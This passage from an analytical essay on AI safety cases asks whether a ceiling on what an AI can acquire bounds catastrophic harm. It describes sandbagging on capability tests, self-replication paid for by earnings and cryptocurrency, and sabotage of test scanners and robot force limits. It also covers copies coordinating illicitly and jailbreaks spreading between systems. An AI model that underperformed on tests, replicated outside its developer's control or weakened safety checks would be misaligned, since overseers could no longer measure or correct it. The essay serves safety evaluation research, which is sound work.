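Permissions can add up in the same way. The DeepMind reviewers warn that many copies, each with only the access its own job requires, may together have nearly as much access as an administrator of the whole network.

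A developer might answer that the copies could not act together. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to investigate this. The developer could monitor messages between copies and estimate how many illicit ones would get through, or measure how much better the systems do at a dangerous task as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Both are difficult. Training a thousand systems to coordinate for a test is a large undertaking, and the systems might deliberately do worse as a group, although checking a random sample of their work should reveal extreme cases.

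Monitoring also belongs in a control argument. For an inability argument, it is safer to add up what all the copies hold and compare the total with c.

Many copies also get many attempts. If each attempt at a large fraud has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Clymer and colleagues explain how much it would help if the developer withdrew every copy as soon as it caught one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

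P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 9%, and the other 90% fail unnoticed, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is at most 10%, however many copies try. That is much lower than 95%, but it depends on the developer's response, so it too belongs in a control argument.

### The system cannot acquire the rest in time

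A test result is a lower bound on how much money a model can earn. A model that earned $4,000 in a test might earn much more with better tools or a different prompt. A scheming model whose plans require money later also has an incentive to underperform on the test.

Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. The developer can show that the model is incapable of it, monitor the model's reasoning for signs of it, or fine-tune the model on examples of excellent performance. Fine-tuning is a poor fit for tests of how much money a model can earn, because the examples have to come from someone at least as good at the task as the model, and they can miss the methods that work best for the model. For instance, examples from honest shopkeepers could steer a model away from hunting for software flaws, even though that might earn far more.

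They also suggest comparing successive models, because a sudden drop in performance on a dangerous task deserves investigation. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when running a simulated vending machine. The drop could have many innocent explanations, but a developer who wanted to base a ceiling on the lower figure should first rule out sandbagging.

Running more tests helps only if they measure different things. DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A developer with five vending-machine simulations likewise has one kind of evidence about a model's ability to earn money.

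Even an accurate measurement of earnings may miss slow accumulation. In the forum post *Here is a little Q&A* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie discusses autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI system copies itself from computer to computer, covers its own costs and adjusts to attempts to stop it. If a chip costs $1 an hour to rent, he points out, much depends on whether the system can steadily earn that amount. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the process as two loops. In the economic loop, the agent's income pays for its computing, storage and transaction fees. In the replication loop, the agent saves until it can afford another server, then starts a copy there.

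Suppose a system earns $1.10 an hour, costs $1 an hour to run and needs $100 to set up a copy. It can afford the first copy after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If every copy does equally well, the number doubles every six weeks, which makes 256 copies after one year and about 131,000 after two. In a 30-day test, the same system would have made $72 in profit. If it had earned 90 cents an hour instead, it would soon have run out of money. Near the break-even point, a small error in measuring income can therefore greatly change the forecast.

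Real growth would be slower, because the copies would compete for the same work. Segerie himself expects their number to level off. Richard Ngo, who disagreed with him in the comments, added that a larger operation is easier to detect and shut down. An agent would also struggle to open a bank account, so *Self-Sovereign Agent* assumes it would pay for its servers in cryptocurrency.

The running costs may also be much higher than $1 an hour. Another commenter, Hjalmar Wijk, roughly estimated the requirements for running a model with 10 trillion parameters on 20 rented machines with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, those 160 chips cost $320 an hour, so $100,000 would last 13 days. This supports an acquisition-based claim about a very large model. But the same machines could run many copies at once, and a smaller model would need far fewer chips.

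Accumulation does not necessarily end when the deployment window closes. If copies have left the developer's servers, they can continue to earn and replicate after the developer withdraws the model.

### Nothing else can replace or obtain the resource

A system that is short of money may be able to use its skill or position to get more, so the developer has to calculate a from everything within the system's reach. Replacement is a separate problem. Estimates of c usually come from what people have needed in the past, but an AI system may use strategies that no human would, so a comparison with humans may understate the risk. Barrett and colleagues list this as an unresolved objection to the inability part of their case, and add that nobody has a better threshold to offer.

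A developer can reduce this problem by counting only the costs that no clever method could avoid. In the earlier example of a $10 million route, only the $1 million of laboratory equipment would count. This makes the premise much easier to defend but removes most of the margin of safety.

### Nobody supplies the resource

Whether anyone will supply the resource depends on other people and other systems, so a developer cannot settle the question by testing the model.

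*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example control argument that requires the developer to claim that nobody will steal the system's weights or modify it to cause serious harm. An acquisition-based claim depends on a similar assumption about theft, because a thief who runs the model on his own chips supplies the compute.

Thieves may also have much more money than the system. Balesni and colleagues expect increasingly capable institutions, including states, to want to steal models as the models improve. If a government ran a stolen model in its own data center, a $100,000 ceiling on what the system could acquire would not limit the resources behind it. If a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model without stealing it.

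People sometimes help a model by mistake. In one of the DeepMind reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests a model in a sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model collects passwords and confidential code, sends some of the passwords outside and sets up a base there. It doesn't need to earn anything first, because the researcher has given it the access it needs to get started. It does need skill at hacking and long-term planning, while stealth and situational awareness are helpful but not required. The reviewers considered the scenario moderately plausible unless a company takes extra precautions.

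Other AI systems could also help. For example, an agent at another company might share its account or chips. Clymer and colleagues describe jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety training) that spread from one AI system to the next like a virus. Such a jailbreak could lead other systems to help a model even though the model's developer had never tested them.

A developer can allow for some of this by estimating s. If the most generous customer lets an agent spend $1 million a month, s is at least $1 million for a one-month window, regardless of how much the agent can earn. Alternatively, the developer can claim only that the system could not cause the harm unaided. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the safety case must then address misuse, theft and accidental help separately.

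### Contributing to a later harm

Suppose a model helps maintain the software that tests future models, and alters it so that a scanner skips certain files. Months later, a more capable model passes the weakened tests and causes a catastrophe. The DeepMind reviewers call this a precursor pathway. In another of their examples, a model that helps develop robots sets force limits 5% to 10% above the range engineers have found safe. The reviewers rated the plausibility of such sabotage as low to moderate but rising. Something similar could happen without sabotage if staff delegated so much work that they no longer understood their own systems.

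It is doubtful whether the earlier model counts as a cause under the definition Clymer and colleagues use. By that definition, a deployment causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the deployment's AI systems, or of systems that originate from the deployment. The earlier model's involvement is indirect, and the catastrophe may come after its deployment window has closed. A developer could therefore have a valid inability argument for each model even if the models together made a catastrophe more likely.

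The omission could be serious. If the weakened tests raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 1% to 1.5%, the increase of 0.5 percentage points is five times the 0.1% threshold.

To cover such cases, a developer has to treat the contribution itself as the harm. Anthropic does this in its sabotage reports, and Balesni and colleagues include poisoned training data among their unacceptable outcomes. But a model that already maintains the tests needs no extra money to weaken them, so c is close to zero and a ceiling cannot help. A ceiling would help only if the contribution were expensive, for example if a model had to rent a large cluster to train its own successor.

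### If a system fails at an easy task

A defender of acquisition tests can accept many of these objections and still argue that the tests are useful. Opening an account, earning some money and renting a server are easy compared with building a weapon or breaking into a military network, so a system that fails at the easy tasks would, on this argument, also fail at the more harmful ones. The exact ceiling on acquisition would then hardly matter, because failing to acquire resources would be a sign of general weakness.

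Ngo and Ryan Greenblatt debated this in the comments on Segerie's post, which called autonomous replication a neglected threat. Ngo argued that replicating systems would operate on the fringes of society, with far less compute than the leading AI companies, while people tried to shut them down. He was much more worried about the millions of other models that people would be giving sensitive work. He said that researchers had introduced replication mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers.

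Greenblatt thought that ruling out replication would mostly rule out the more direct dangers, so replication could serve as a threshold that somewhat bounds the risk. Ngo agreed that it would rule out most danger, but only because replication is "quite a low bar". He argued that most people could do the tasks involved in buying compute, while the more plausible threats require expert or superhuman hacking. Greenblatt guessed that replication would require the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that this was probably right.

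If a test is easy, failing it is informative, but passing it reveals little about how dangerous a system is. Developers therefore lose this defense early, because they cannot use it once their model passes such tests, even if the model is harmless. By summer 2025, the best models were already succeeding on the RepliBench tasks more often than not.

The defense also assumes that models learn easy and hard tasks in the same order as people. In these trials, GPT-6.2 Astra failed at the easy task of running real businesses but succeeded at the hard task of attacking the simulated Zero Energy network. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the business trial was so short. A model that good at hacking could probably also steal money, but a fair test of acquisition would then have to include hacking and theft, and the test would no longer be easy.

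Failing an acquisition test is less reassuring the more often dangerous models fail it too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and harmless models fail the test 95% of the time. If dangerous models fail only 1% of the time, a failure reduces that 10% chance to about 0.1%. If they fail 60% of the time, because their skills are uneven or they are sandbagging, a failure reduces it only to 6.6%. Nobody has measured these rates for real models.

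In a more specific defense, Wijk argued that hiding from the authorities requires a good deal of cybersecurity skill, so if a system clearly lacked that skill, this would be a fairly strong argument that it could not pose a threat. Greenblatt agreed about systems hiding from the authorities, but pointed out that an AI company might give a system huge affordances internally, with minimal controls by default, and the system could use those to cause serious problems. Wijk accepted that his claim was too broad and limited it to rogue agents operating independently.

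Greenblatt added that this risk did not seem that bad, but it looks worse after METR's 2026 finding about small rogue deployments. His objection also shows that the easy-task defense confuses how bad a harm is with how hard it is to cause. An agent with the right permissions could delete a hospital's records with one command, while running a profitable shop takes months of good decisions.

### Verdicts for the six inputs

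The table below assumes that a developer has good evidence for a ceiling on what a system could acquire. It shows how far that ceiling would limit a harm when the limiting input is resources, access or skill. Any other evidence that concerns the developer's own restrictions supports a control argument rather than an inability argument.

| Limiting input | Verdict | Condition for the verdict | Other evidence the safety case needs |
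|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Bounded | The system has to pay for every route itself, and the ceiling covers all copies, theft and gifts | The lowest cost of any route, with an expiry date; tests of the most lucrative work the model can do, including crime |
| Compute | Partly bounded | The ceiling holds for large training runs that the system would have to pay for, but not for cheap uses of existing models or for compute that others supply | How much compute users and operators provide; what the model's permissions let it run |
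| Human labor | Partly bounded | The ceiling holds for paid work that people would do without knowing its purpose, but not for willing accomplices or work that AI can do | Tests of persuasion; a step-by-step account of which tasks still need people |
| Physical access | Partly bounded | The ceiling holds where access is for sale, but not where guards or licenses control it | The security of sites and materials; whether anyone can operate the equipment remotely |
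| Privileged position | Untouched | Someone has granted the position, or the system can gain it cheaply through skill or persuasion; a ceiling helps only if the system must buy it | An inventory of permissions; tests of hacking and deception; monitoring; evidence about the model's goals |
| Scarce expertise | Untouched | The model already has the skill or can lend it to a user; a ceiling helps only if the system must hire experts | Direct tests of the model's skill; trials with both novices and experts |
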